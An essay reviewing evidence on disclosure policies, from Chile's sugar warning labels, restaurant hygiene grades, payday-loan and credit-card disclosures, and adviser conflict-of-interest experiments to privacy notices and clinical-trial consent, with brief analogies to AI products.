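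Bunching also shows a weakness of any pass-or-fail label. A company gains nothing from the label by going further below the limit than it has to, and a company whose cereal is far above the limit may not bother to improve it.

To work out whether shoppers were better off, the researchers built a model in which a cereal's value is its taste minus its price and its harm to health. Shoppers choose based on the harm they expect, but how well off they end up depends on the actual harm. Suppose a cereal's taste is worth $5 to a shopper, it costs $3, and it does $2.50 of harm, which the shopper believes is only $1. The shopper buys it expecting to come out $1 ahead, but ends up 50 cents worse off. A label that corrects the belief prevents that loss.

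The researchers then simulated Chile's labels, first with only shoppers responding and then with companies free to respond as well.

| What can change in the simulation | Average gain per shopper per year |
|---|---|
| Shoppers' choices | $0.27 |
| Choices and prices | $0.25 |
| Choices, prices and recipes | $0.46 |

The full gain of 46 cents is 1.8% of what people spent on cereal, and would have been much smaller without new recipes. The healthier recipes cost more to make, which raised prices. The model assumes that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones, so the true gain is smaller if they taste worse.

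Although the labels were successful and people buy cereal often, they achieved only 8% of the gain that shoppers would have got from knowing exactly what was in every cereal. A warning that shows only whether a product exceeds a threshold leaves out most of the facts about it.

### Labels or a sugar tax?

Barahona and colleagues also compared the best possible sugar label with the best possible sugar tax. The tax, at 0.3 cents per gram, cut sugar intake by 31% more than the label did, but shoppers' overall gain was 29.5% lower under the tax, even with the revenue returned to them. A tax changes what everyone pays, including people who knew about the sugar and wanted it anyway, while a label mainly affects people who were mistaken about the sugar content. Labels were also better for poorer families, who in the United States tend to buy more sugary food and know less about nutrition.

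This result assumes that ignorance is the only problem. If people eat sugar that they know they will regret, or if others pay part of their medical bills, the harm is greater than even a fully informed buyer would take into account. The estimates used in the study put the full harm at 1.5 times what buyers count if it includes costs to others, and at 2.1 times if it also includes buyers' own mistakes. The higher this multiple, the better the tax does compared with the label, because a tax raises the price whatever the buyer believes or cares about.

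### Beyond cereal

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, looked at all the food that Walmart's regular customers in Chile bought. Sugar fell from 27.3 to 24.9 grams per dollar spent, or 9%, and calories fell by 6%. Healthier choices and healthier recipes both contributed, and the reductions lasted for the two years the data cover.

People switched brands within a kind of food, such as from one cereal to another, but did not switch between kinds, such as from cereal to eggs or fruit. Purchases of soft drinks with a warning fell about 10% relative to those without, compared with 26% for cereal, and candy showed no clear change. Shoppers already knew which soft drinks were sugary (the correlation between their guesses and the actual sugar content was 0.94), so they learned little from the warnings.

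Labels were introduced across Chile at about the same time, so there is no unlabelled part of the country to use for comparison. The same law banned selling labelled products in schools and advertising them to children under 14, and these bans may account for part of the fall. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (Evans, O'Flaherty and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about another estimate from Chile, in which people bought 8.3% fewer calories. It also cites a 3.9% reduction in the calorie content of products, but with a range from a 12.5% fall to a 5% rise.

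Evans and colleagues used evidence like this to predict the effects of Chilean-style warnings in England. Their central estimate is that obesity would fall by 4.44 percentage points and that 110,000 fewer people would die of obesity-related causes over 20 years. The estimate of deaths prevented is very uncertain, with a range of 2,000 to 420,000. They also assume that shoppers would respond as strongly in year 20 as in year one, but nobody has studied a label's effects for that long.

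### What did the trans-fat ban add to the label?

Trans fat is a useful case because the United States tried a label and then took stronger measures. From January 2006 the FDA required packaged food to state its trans-fat content. Many companies changed their recipes, and the FDA later estimated that the average American's intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012, a drop of 78%. The label doesn't account for the whole drop, because newspapers were also covering the danger, campaigners were suing food companies, and New York City began restricting trans fat in restaurants in 2007.

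In 2015 the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were no longer "generally recognized as safe". That status had let companies use the oils without FDA approval, which they now needed. Most uses had to stop by June 2018, though the FDA allowed extra time for some products.

The ban, as people usually call it, addressed several gaps that the label had left. The label had to appear on packaged food but not on a restaurant's fries. Companies could also round anything below half a gram per serving down to zero, so a person who ate five servings with 0.4 grams each would get 2 grams of trans fat from food labelled as having none. And the label did not protect people who kept buying products that contained the fat, whether from habit, because of low prices or because they didn't read the packet. In 2013 the FDA cited an estimate that removing the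 remaining trans fat could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. If that is even roughly right, the trans fat that remained was still a serious danger, even though labelling had removed most of it.

The trans fat label probably made the ban easier, however. By 2015 companies had spent a decade finding substitutes, so the FDA could remove the oils without causing food shortages. But a label isn't a necessary first step. Denmark limited artificial trans fat directly in 2004. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) cites an estimate that this limit cut deaths from coronary heart disease by 26.5 per 100,000 people a year.

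### Did restaurant grades prevent food poisoning?

Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the favourite example of successful disclosure. In January 1998 Los Angeles County told restaurants to display a card in the window with the grade, A, B or C, from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and fell by 1% at C-grade restaurants, and the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003. The project adds that inspectors may have become more lenient, which would account for some of the new As.

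Fung, Graham and Weil treat the grades as a model for other disclosure rules, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted something similar. But the finding about hospital admissions has not held up well.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) uses records going back to 1983 and shows that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked around 1994. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when the grades arrived. The comparison made the grades look effective because Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so its admissions had no similar peak to fall from.

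Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their grading, and found the same "effect" there. A better comparison showed that admissions for food poisoning fell by about 17% after 1998 in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, so the grades had no apparent effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stand by the decline relative to central and northern California but accept that it is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the benefits of grading may have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible because Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants to inspect, and the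 full benefit would have had to reach ten counties within three months. Their simpler explanation is that the outbreak seems to have come mainly from one large egg ranch, and the authorities responded with pasteurisation and stricter rules on testing and vaccination. If they are right, a well-known success credited to disclosure was largely due to safety rules on farms.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers, so the grades may well have made kitchens cleaner. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that grades help. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began there than in the three years before. *Foodborne Outbreak Rates Associated with Restaurant Inspection Grading and Posting* (2022) notes that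 a national survey linked posting results at restaurants to fewer outbreaks. However, places that post results may also inspect more carefully.

Los Angeles had been inspecting restaurants long before 1998, but Jin and Leslie, writing in the economics magazine Choices, call those inspections a "fairly imperfect device" for assuring hygiene. The grades were meant to make the inspections work better. Because an official has judged the kitchen, the grades are closer to certification than to simple disclosure, and they offer little support for doing without official judgment.

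### Which labels work?

Simple labels work better than detailed ones. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song et al., 2021) pooled 134 studies of labels that interpret the facts for the shopper. Nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light labels, which mark each nutrient red, amber or green. If 20% of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, these figures imply that 47% would with a warning and 27% would with a traffic-light label.

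Producers also respond more to labels that give a clear judgement of the food than to labels that give only numbers. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan reviewed 39 studies of how producers react to labels on the front of packets. Labels with a clear message usually led to some reformulation, while the two studies of number-only labels found none. The American trans-fat label gave only a number, and was on the back of the packet, but anyone can understand "0 g", and companies can aim for it.

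Someone has to decide how much sugar triggers a warning. In the model of Chile's cereal market, a limit of 16.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams would give shoppers the most information, but a limit of 8.5 grams would leave them 20% better off because it would push companies to remove more sugar. Chile's government set its own limits, and its experts did much of the evaluation for shoppers. Friedman's informed buyer could still buy the cereal, but would be relying on an official judgment of how much sugar is too much.

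When labels are voluntary, many companies with bad products don't use them. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan found that voluntary labels with a clear message appeared on fewer than 35% of products, mostly the healthier ones. Restaurants behaved similarly in Maricopa County, Arizona, which let them decide whether to post a hygiene grade. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, although unraveling should have pushed nearly everyone to disclose.

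Frequent purchases probably also help. The average customer in the Chilean study bought cereal 11 times a year, so a shopper who missed the warning in June could notice it in July, and a company could soon see its sales slipping. A hospital that buys one AI system every five years has far fewer chances to learn to use such warnings, and its supplier would wait much longer to see any effect on sales.

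Finally, the producer must be able to fix the problem at a reasonable cost. In Chile, nearly all the yogurts over the sugar limit dropped below it, but only about 5% of the cookies did. Yogurt makers could replace sugar with cheap sweeteners, which carry no warning of their own. Sugar also gives a cookie bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble, so most cookie makers kept their recipes and accepted the label. An AI developer that discloses a fault nobody yet knows how to remove is in much the same position.

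## Do financial disclosures protect borrowers and investors?

Finance is a harder test of disclosure than food because mistakes are harder to undo. Someone who takes out the wrong mortgage may be stuck with it for years. Borrowers and investors also tend to rely on advice from people who earn money from the sale. Finance is in some ways closer to AI than food is, since the products are complicated and the seller knows much more about them than the buyer.

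### Can borrowers understand a mortgage form?

American lenders have long had to give mortgage customers a written statement of costs. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007), a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, tested whether people understood it. The researchers gave 819 recent mortgage customers the paperwork for two imaginary loans and asked up to 25 questions about the terms. Half used the forms then in use by lenders, and half used a three-page form the researchers had designed, with the main costs on the first page.

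People using the old forms got 61% of the answers right. About half couldn't say how much the loan was for, and 37% couldn't tell which of the two loans was cheaper. Customers of mainstream lenders did only slightly better than customers of subprime lenders, who serve people with poor credit.

With the new form, people answered 80% of the questions correctly, and only 13% got the loan amount wrong. But 24% still couldn't tell which loan was cheaper. One loan had a balloon payment, a large sum due at the end, and 30% of people missed it with either form, even though the new form highlighted it.

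The test probably made the forms look more useful than they are, because people could tell from the questions what to look for. Lacko and Pappalardo also interviewed 36 recent borrowers about their own mortgages. Many had loans that cost significantly more than they thought, and some seemed to learn this during the interview. Several had spent a lot of time comparing offers. The study shows that a better form helps people understand a loan, but it didn't measure whether they would then choose a different loan.

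### Putting the cost in dollars

A payday loan is a small cash advance that the borrower repays, with a fee, on the next payday. A fee of $15 per $100 on a two-week loan amounts to an annual percentage rate (APR) of nearly 400%. Many borrowers renew the loan when it falls due and pay the fee again.

Lenders must state the APR, but many customers still don't know it. Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, surveyed 185 payday customers by phone. About half said they didn't know the typical APR, and many of the others gave a figure close to the fee, such as 15%.

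These customers had all taken part in an experiment that the researchers ran a few months earlier with a national chain of payday lenders. The lender handed over the cash in envelopes printed with messages. One message compared the APR of a payday loan (443%) with that of a credit card (16%) and other loans. Another gave the fees in dollars for borrowing $300, which were $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $15 for three months on a credit card. The last showed how often people typically renew a loan. A control group got the usual envelope. The researchers randomised the envelopes by store and day across 77 stores and followed 1,441 customers for about four months.

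Customers in the control group borrowed in 54% of the pay periods that followed. The dollar message reduced this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. The other two messages had smaller effects on whether people borrowed, and these may have been due to chance. The dollar message reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, the APR message by $38 and the renewal message by $28.

Only about a fifth of eligible customers took part, and some of them may have gone to another lender instead. The dollar message worked just as well where the store had no competitor in its zip code, though only 66 participants used such stores. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the blog Credit Slips, pointed out that lenders' behaviour stayed fixed during the experiment. If the law required the message everywhere, lenders might raise prices or find ways to distract customers from it.

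Texas provided a test of this in January 2012, when it began requiring payday lenders to give customers a sheet with all three messages before every loan. *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2021) found that lending fell by 13% in the first six months and that prices didn't rise. The published version (Wang and Burke, 2022) puts the fall at 12%. That is very close to the experiment's result, even though lenders could now respond.

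Austin and Dallas also limited the loans themselves. A loan couldn't exceed 20% of the borrower's gross monthly income, and the borrower had to pay off a quarter of the original loan at each renewal. Lending fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas, far more than under the disclosure rule, but only when the cities began enforcing the limits, four to six months after they became law.

Less lending doesn't necessarily leave people better off. A lending limit also affects people who understand the cost and urgently need to repair a car. Wang and Burke note that researchers disagree about whether payday loans help or harm borrowers overall. Bertrand and Morse leave open whether the customers who kept borrowing had good reasons or needed a stronger message.

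### Fee limits and disclosure in the same law

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 allows a more direct comparison, because it both restricted fees and required a new disclosure. It covered consumer credit cards but not small-business cards, which are otherwise similar. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) compared the two types of card before and after the law took effect, using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks.

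The law capped most late fees at $25 and stopped banks from charging customers for going over their credit limit unless the customers had explicitly agreed to such fees. The disclosure on monthly statements showed how long the debt would last if the customer made only the minimum payment, and the monthly payment needed to clear it in 36 months.

Larger payments can save borrowers a substantial amount. Suppose a customer owes $1,000 at the average interest rate of 16.5% and buys nothing more on the card. Paying $20 a month, a typical minimum, would take nearly seven years and cost about $660 in interest. Paying about $35 a month would take three years and cost about $260.

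| | Fee limits | Repayment disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Fees fell by 1.6% of average balances | Share of accounts paying at about the 36-month rate rose from 5.3% to 5.7% |
| Customers' savings per year | $11.9 billion | At most $57 million |

The fee limits therefore saved customers at least 200 times as much as the disclosure did. The researchers found no sign that banks made up for the lost fees by charging more interest or lending less, but they couldn't rule out that banks recovered up to 61% of those fees through interest.

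The comparison is a little unfair to disclosure, because many customers who banked online would have seen the new information only if they opened a PDF of their statement. But $57 million may still overstate the benefit. Agarwal and colleagues found no change in total repayments, and they couldn't tell whether the customers who switched to the 36-month amount would otherwise have paid more or less. A customer who had been paying $106 a month on that $1,000 debt would have cleared it in ten months, with about $63 in interest. If they took the $35 figure as a recommendation, the disclosure would have cost them almost $200.

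The rule on over-limit fees still let customers agree to the fees, yet the fees fell almost to zero. The rule worked because it protected customers who did nothing, whereas the disclosure helped only those who read it and then made larger payments. An AI company could similarly leave a risky feature off until the user turns it on.

### Does a shorter prospectus help investors?

US securities regulation relies heavily on disclosure rather than on officials judging whether an investment is good. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money, must provide a prospectus that sometimes runs to hundreds of pages, and two-thirds of investors don't read it before buying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore let funds send a summary of two to four pages.

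*How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested the SEC's proposed format on 186 members of Harvard's non-faculty staff. Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. They would receive 0.1% of the final value of one of these portfolios, or about $100, so they had good reason to choose carefully. Some got full prospectuses, some got only summaries, and others got summaries but could ask for the full versions.

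The summaries made no detectable difference to the fees people paid or the past returns of the funds they chose, but they did save time. Participants with the short version took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 31.2 for those with the full one, according to *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals Mutual Fund Choices*, the FINRA Foundation's summary of the research. Participants with the short version were no more confident in their choices.

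Many participants also seemed not to understand sales charges, which investors pay when they buy or sell a fund. These charges matter most to people who will sell soon, because their returns have little time to make up for them. Yet participants whose payment depended on a single month's returns chose portfolios with charges averaging two percentage points above the cheapest option, or an extra $200 on a $10,000 investment. To justify that, they would have had to expect their funds to beat the cheapest ones by about 24 percentage points a year.

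The sample was small, partly because the researchers threw out data from 125 other people after finding errors in the materials, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the mistake over sales charges was large, and the summary didn't correct it.

### What happens when an adviser admits a conflict?

Many people buy financial products on the advice of someone who gains from the sale. Regulators often require the adviser to disclose this conflict of interest, so that clients can treat the advice with suspicion. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make things worse.

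Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. It involved 147 students. Some acted as clients, who estimated the value of coins in jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Clients in every group earned more for accurate estimates. In one group, advisers also earned more when their clients were accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when their clients guessed too high, and the clients knew this in only one of those groups.

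| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Clients' average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Clients' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Clients' average pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advice by $4. Clients discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than when the conflict was hidden, so their estimates rose. The fall in clients' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the increase in their errors was clear.

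Clients who knew about the conflict gave estimates that were almost exactly right on average. This was partly luck, because students tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice offset that. Individual clients still made large errors in both directions. They knew the advice was probably too high but not by how much, so some may have discounted it too much and others too little.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. One is strategic, because an adviser who expects the client to discount the figure can start with a higher one. The other is moral licensing, where advisers feel less guilty about misleading people who "have been warned". Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Clients, meanwhile, find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, even if they know it is unreliable.

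Estimating coins in a jar is an artificial task, so the researchers ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of real houses. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. A direct replication has since confirmed that disclosure made this advice more biased. The replication alone found little effect on clients, but the two studies combined show that clients earned less after disclosure.

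Clients may also feel awkward about rejecting the advice. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosure could reduce trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it. A client who knows that an adviser earns a commission may feel that saying no would cost the adviser money or sound like an accusation.

### When disclosure makes advice better

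Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. They found that disclosure helped when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation (Koch and Schmidt), when clients could punish bad advice (Church and Kuang), and in medical settings, where advisers are supposed to put patients first (Sah).

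Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's study, for example, advisers knew that the answer lay within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was clearly lying. Real advisers are more likely to persuade themselves that the product that pays them most is also best for the client. The criticism is reasonable, although Cain has an interest in defending his earlier findings. It also suggests that disclosure might work when clients can later find out whether the advice was good.

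In another experiment with coin jars, however, Deck and Tracy (2021) found in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that concern for reputation restrained self-serving advice only when advisers did not have to disclose their conflict of interest.

Disclosure may do more good if advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. Medical Xpress (2014) reports an experiment in which advisers could choose whether to accept payments that created a conflict. 63% accepted when they didn't have to disclose the conflict, compared with 33% when they did, and advice was significantly less biased when disclosure was required. This resembles the way food companies reformulate products in response to labeling rules.

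Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether this happens outside the laboratory. Deck and Tracy cite a finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. But a federal law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public had little effect on the average payment, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

### Why did the payday message work?

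Of the disclosures aimed at borrowers and investors, the payday message has the best evidence of changing what people did. Payday loans are simple, as Wang and Burke point out, and the message gave customers a figure they could use straight away, such as a cost of $270 for three months of borrowing. By contrast, a client who learns that an adviser has a conflict of interest still has to guess how much it has distorted the advice.

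Payday borrowers, like buyers of breakfast cereal, had many chances to act on the message. Participants in the experiment had taken out about nine payday loans each in the previous year, so a message that came with one loan could influence their decision about the next.

Stating the cost in dollars isn't enough by itself, because the credit card statements did that too and had very little effect. The payday message was hard to miss on an envelope full of cash, while the repayment disclosure was one item on a statement that many customers never opened. Acting on the disclosure also meant finding extra money every month, which people in debt may not have had.

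## Do privacy notices and consent forms produce informed choices?

The fee limits on credit cards protected customers whether or not they read anything. Privacy notices and consent forms depend much more on the person's agreement. American privacy law has mostly followed "notice and choice", in which a company describes what it does with people's data and anyone who objects can go elsewhere. In medicine, researchers normally can't enrol a competent adult in a trial without that person's informed consent. People who join trials know much more about what they have agreed to than people who click "I agree" on a website, but they still understand less than informed consent implies.

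### Who reads the terms?

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

A few careful buyers could keep a seller honest for everyone else if losing them would hurt its sales enough. In the biscuit example, 4% of customers were enough to justify a new recipe. But if only two shoppers in 1,000 look at the licence, a software company could lose all of them over an unfair term and still keep 99.8% of its shoppers.

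These were software licences. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) found no similar field study of privacy policies, but experiments suggest that people ignore those too. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and asked students to sign up. According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the 543 students believed that their university was working with the company. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which 93% accepted. The terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, but 98% of the students missed these clauses.

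The university's apparent involvement probably made the students more trusting. Still, people have a good reason not to read such documents, because there are far too many of them. McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* treats reading time as a form of payment. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies* explains their 2008 estimate. A typical policy had about 2,500 words and took ten minutes to read, and the average American visited 1,462 websites a year. Reading every policy would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Tkacik's *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (2017) reports that Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, doesn't spend that long on them.

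Even 244 hours may not be enough, because websites also pass data to other companies that have their own policies. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) put the average time needed to read a site's policy and those of its partners at over 84 minutes. At that rate, 1,462 sites would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, though the true figure would be lower because many sites share partners. The study also found that policies disclosed fewer than 15% of the data transfers it could trace to a particular company, so someone who read every policy would still not know where most of that data went.

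### Would a simpler notice help?

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that simplifying privacy notices neither left people better informed nor changed what they did. It tested notices that followed expert advice on clear presentation, as well as warning boxes that listed only the practices people would least expect.

Ben-Shahar had argued in a book that privacy disclosures are useless. He and Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with him, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. That makes the result more credible, but one experiment can't rule out every design, and a better mortgage form did help people understand a loan. Waldman (2018), in *Privacy, Notice, and Design*, argues that privacy policies fail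 because lawyers write them for other lawyers, and that design can either limit or increase people's control over their data.

Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt offers two main choices, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Unless the user taps "Allow", the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the phone. Apple also forbids apps from locking out people who refuse.

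This prompt avoids several problems of the long notice. It asks about one practice, and the user must answer before continuing. Refusing takes one tap and the user keeps the app, whereas someone who objects to a clause in a privacy policy can usually only stop using the service. People may still not know what tracking involves, but those who dislike the idea can refuse it.

A prompt suits a yes-or-no question, but people would soon tap without thinking if an app asked 30 such questions. Somebody must also enforce the user's answer. Apple controls the identifier, but an app might recognise the phone another way, and most users would never know. Warnings inside AI products can also appear at the moment of use, but they usually don't offer users a choice.

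### Are app privacy labels accurate?

App stores also show privacy labels, which summarise an app's use of data much as a food label summarises ingredients. Apple introduced them in 2020 and Google in 2022 (*Unpacking Privacy Labels*, 2023). The developer fills in the label, listing the kinds of data the app collects, such as location or contacts.

Some people do seem to notice privacy labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a finding that demand for an app falls when its label shows that it collects sensitive data. This gives developers a reason to collect less, but also a reason to leave things off the label. The same paper cites research showing that very few developers made labels voluntarily, contrary to what the theory of unraveling predicts. Those who had to add a label to update an app probably under-reported what they collected.

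*Lalaine* (2022) checked the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps against the data the apps actually sent, and found labels that broke Apple's rules. Most studies instead compare the label with the app's privacy policy, which is easier. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) did this for 6,051 Android apps, using an AI model to read the policies. The label and policy differed on about a third of the points compared, usually because the label left out something the policy mentioned. Over 90% of the apps had at least one mismatch.

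The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers compared 28 points per app, checking whether it collected and whether it shared each of 14 kinds of data. If the method wrongly reported a mismatch on just 5% of points, it would flag about three-quarters of apps even if every label were accurate. But an error rate that low couldn't explain disagreement on a third of all points. A bigger uncertainty is which document is wrong, since a cautious lawyer may write a policy that covers data the app never collects.

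The privacy labels don't seem to have led developers to change their apps much either. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) describes a comparison of 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced labels, which found that the apps had not changed how they used data. It also describes an earlier study whose participants found the labels useful when they saw examples, though many didn't trust them to be accurate. Chile's food warnings were easier to check, because anyone with a laboratory can measure the sugar in a cereal. Finding out what data an app sends, and to whom, takes specialist work on each app, and the next update may change the answer.

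### What do people in medical trials understand?

The rule that medical research requires participants' consent dates from the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on human beings (*Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*). Today, people considering a clinical trial usually get a written form and a conversation with someone who can answer questions.

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents of child participants, understood.

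| What the studies asked about | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Nature of the study (that it is research) | 74.7% |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Alternative treatment for those who withdraw | 64.1% |
| That the study compares treatments | 62.9% |
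| That the treatment may not succeed | 62.4% |
| At least one specific risk, which they could name | 54.9% |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

About three-quarters of trial participants knew they could say no or leave. They were much less clear about how a trial differs from ordinary care. A doctor normally picks the treatment that seems best for the patient, and someone who doesn't understand randomisation may think a trial works the same way. Critically ill patients, who might have the most at stake, were less likely than others to be able to name a risk. Understanding did not improve on any of these points over 30 years.

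Individual studies differ widely from the averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies in which the share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. People also overestimate their own understanding. In an Argentine study, 51% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored that well on a test.

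Some of this variation probably comes from the tests used to measure understanding. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, examined 148 studies and found only three measures of understanding with good evidence of reliability and validity. The most widely used questionnaire was not among them. PLoS ONE published an updated meta-analysis in 2024 but withdrew it in a *Retraction* (2025), so Tam and colleagues' estimates are still the ones to use, with some caution.

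A signature is poor evidence that the signer has read the form. *Interactive Informed Consent* describes a survey in an emergency department where only 53% of those who agreed to take part read the two-page consent form, and most of those who did spent less than a minute on it. It also cites a 1982 study of research patients in American veterans' hospitals. All of them had signed consent forms on file, yet 28% did not know they were research subjects.

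### What makes consent better informed?

Talking to people helps them understand what they are consenting to. Flory and Emanuel reviewed the early trials in 2004 and concluded that more one-to-one conversation was the most promising method. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) pooled a larger set of trials and found that longer discussions improved understanding. In one trial with 230 cancer patients, a phone call from a nurse raised the average understanding score from 66% to 83%. Videos and computer presentations had no clear effect. A 2026 trial, *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, also found that adding a video to the text made no difference.

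The evidence on better forms is harder to interpret. Nishimura and colleagues' pooled estimate for improved forms is more than three times their estimate for longer discussions, but only 41% of the improved forms they reviewed produced a statistically significant gain. The largest test came later, in a real HIV treatment trial. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* covered 4,229 participants, and 80.2% of those given the short form understood the purpose of randomisation, compared with 82% of those given the standard one. The short form saved people time and did no harm, but it didn't leave them better informed.

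Shorter, plainer consent forms can improve understanding, but how much is cut may matter. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared a drug company's 21-page form for a stroke-prevention trial with two plainer rewrites, one of 14 pages and one of three. People who read the original answered 65.7% of questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for the 14-page version and 69.3% for the three-page version. Only 31% of people with the original could name the drug's most common risk, compared with 68% of those with the 14-page version.

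These 334 people were healthy volunteers imagining they were patients, and timers on each page encouraged them to read everything. Busy or frightened patients would probably gain less. The three groups also did not differ significantly in their willingness to join the trial. A good form can therefore make people better informed without visibly changing what they choose, though the study may have been too small to detect a change.

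### Why trials also need an ethics committee

By Tam and colleagues' figures, about 450 of the participants in a 1,000-person trial would be unable to name a single risk. That would be frightening if consent were the only safeguard in medical research, but in most countries an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve a drug trial before researchers can recruit for it. Consent supplements that approval.

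Before anyone is invited to join a clinical trial, an ethics committee considers whether they should be. Under US rules, it has to check that the researchers have kept risks as low as they reasonably can, and that the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained justify the remaining risks. This review protects people who don't read the consent form, misunderstand it or are too ill to concentrate.

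Consent lets each person decide whether to take part. Suppose a trial requires six extra hospital visits and carries a small risk of bleeding. The committee may reasonably find that acceptable, but it can't know that one patient lives three hours from the hospital or that another is terrified of bleeding because of a relative's death. Tam and colleagues describe two goals of consent, respecting people's autonomy and protecting them from harm. Because the committee has already rejected the worst trials, participants depend less on consent for protection.

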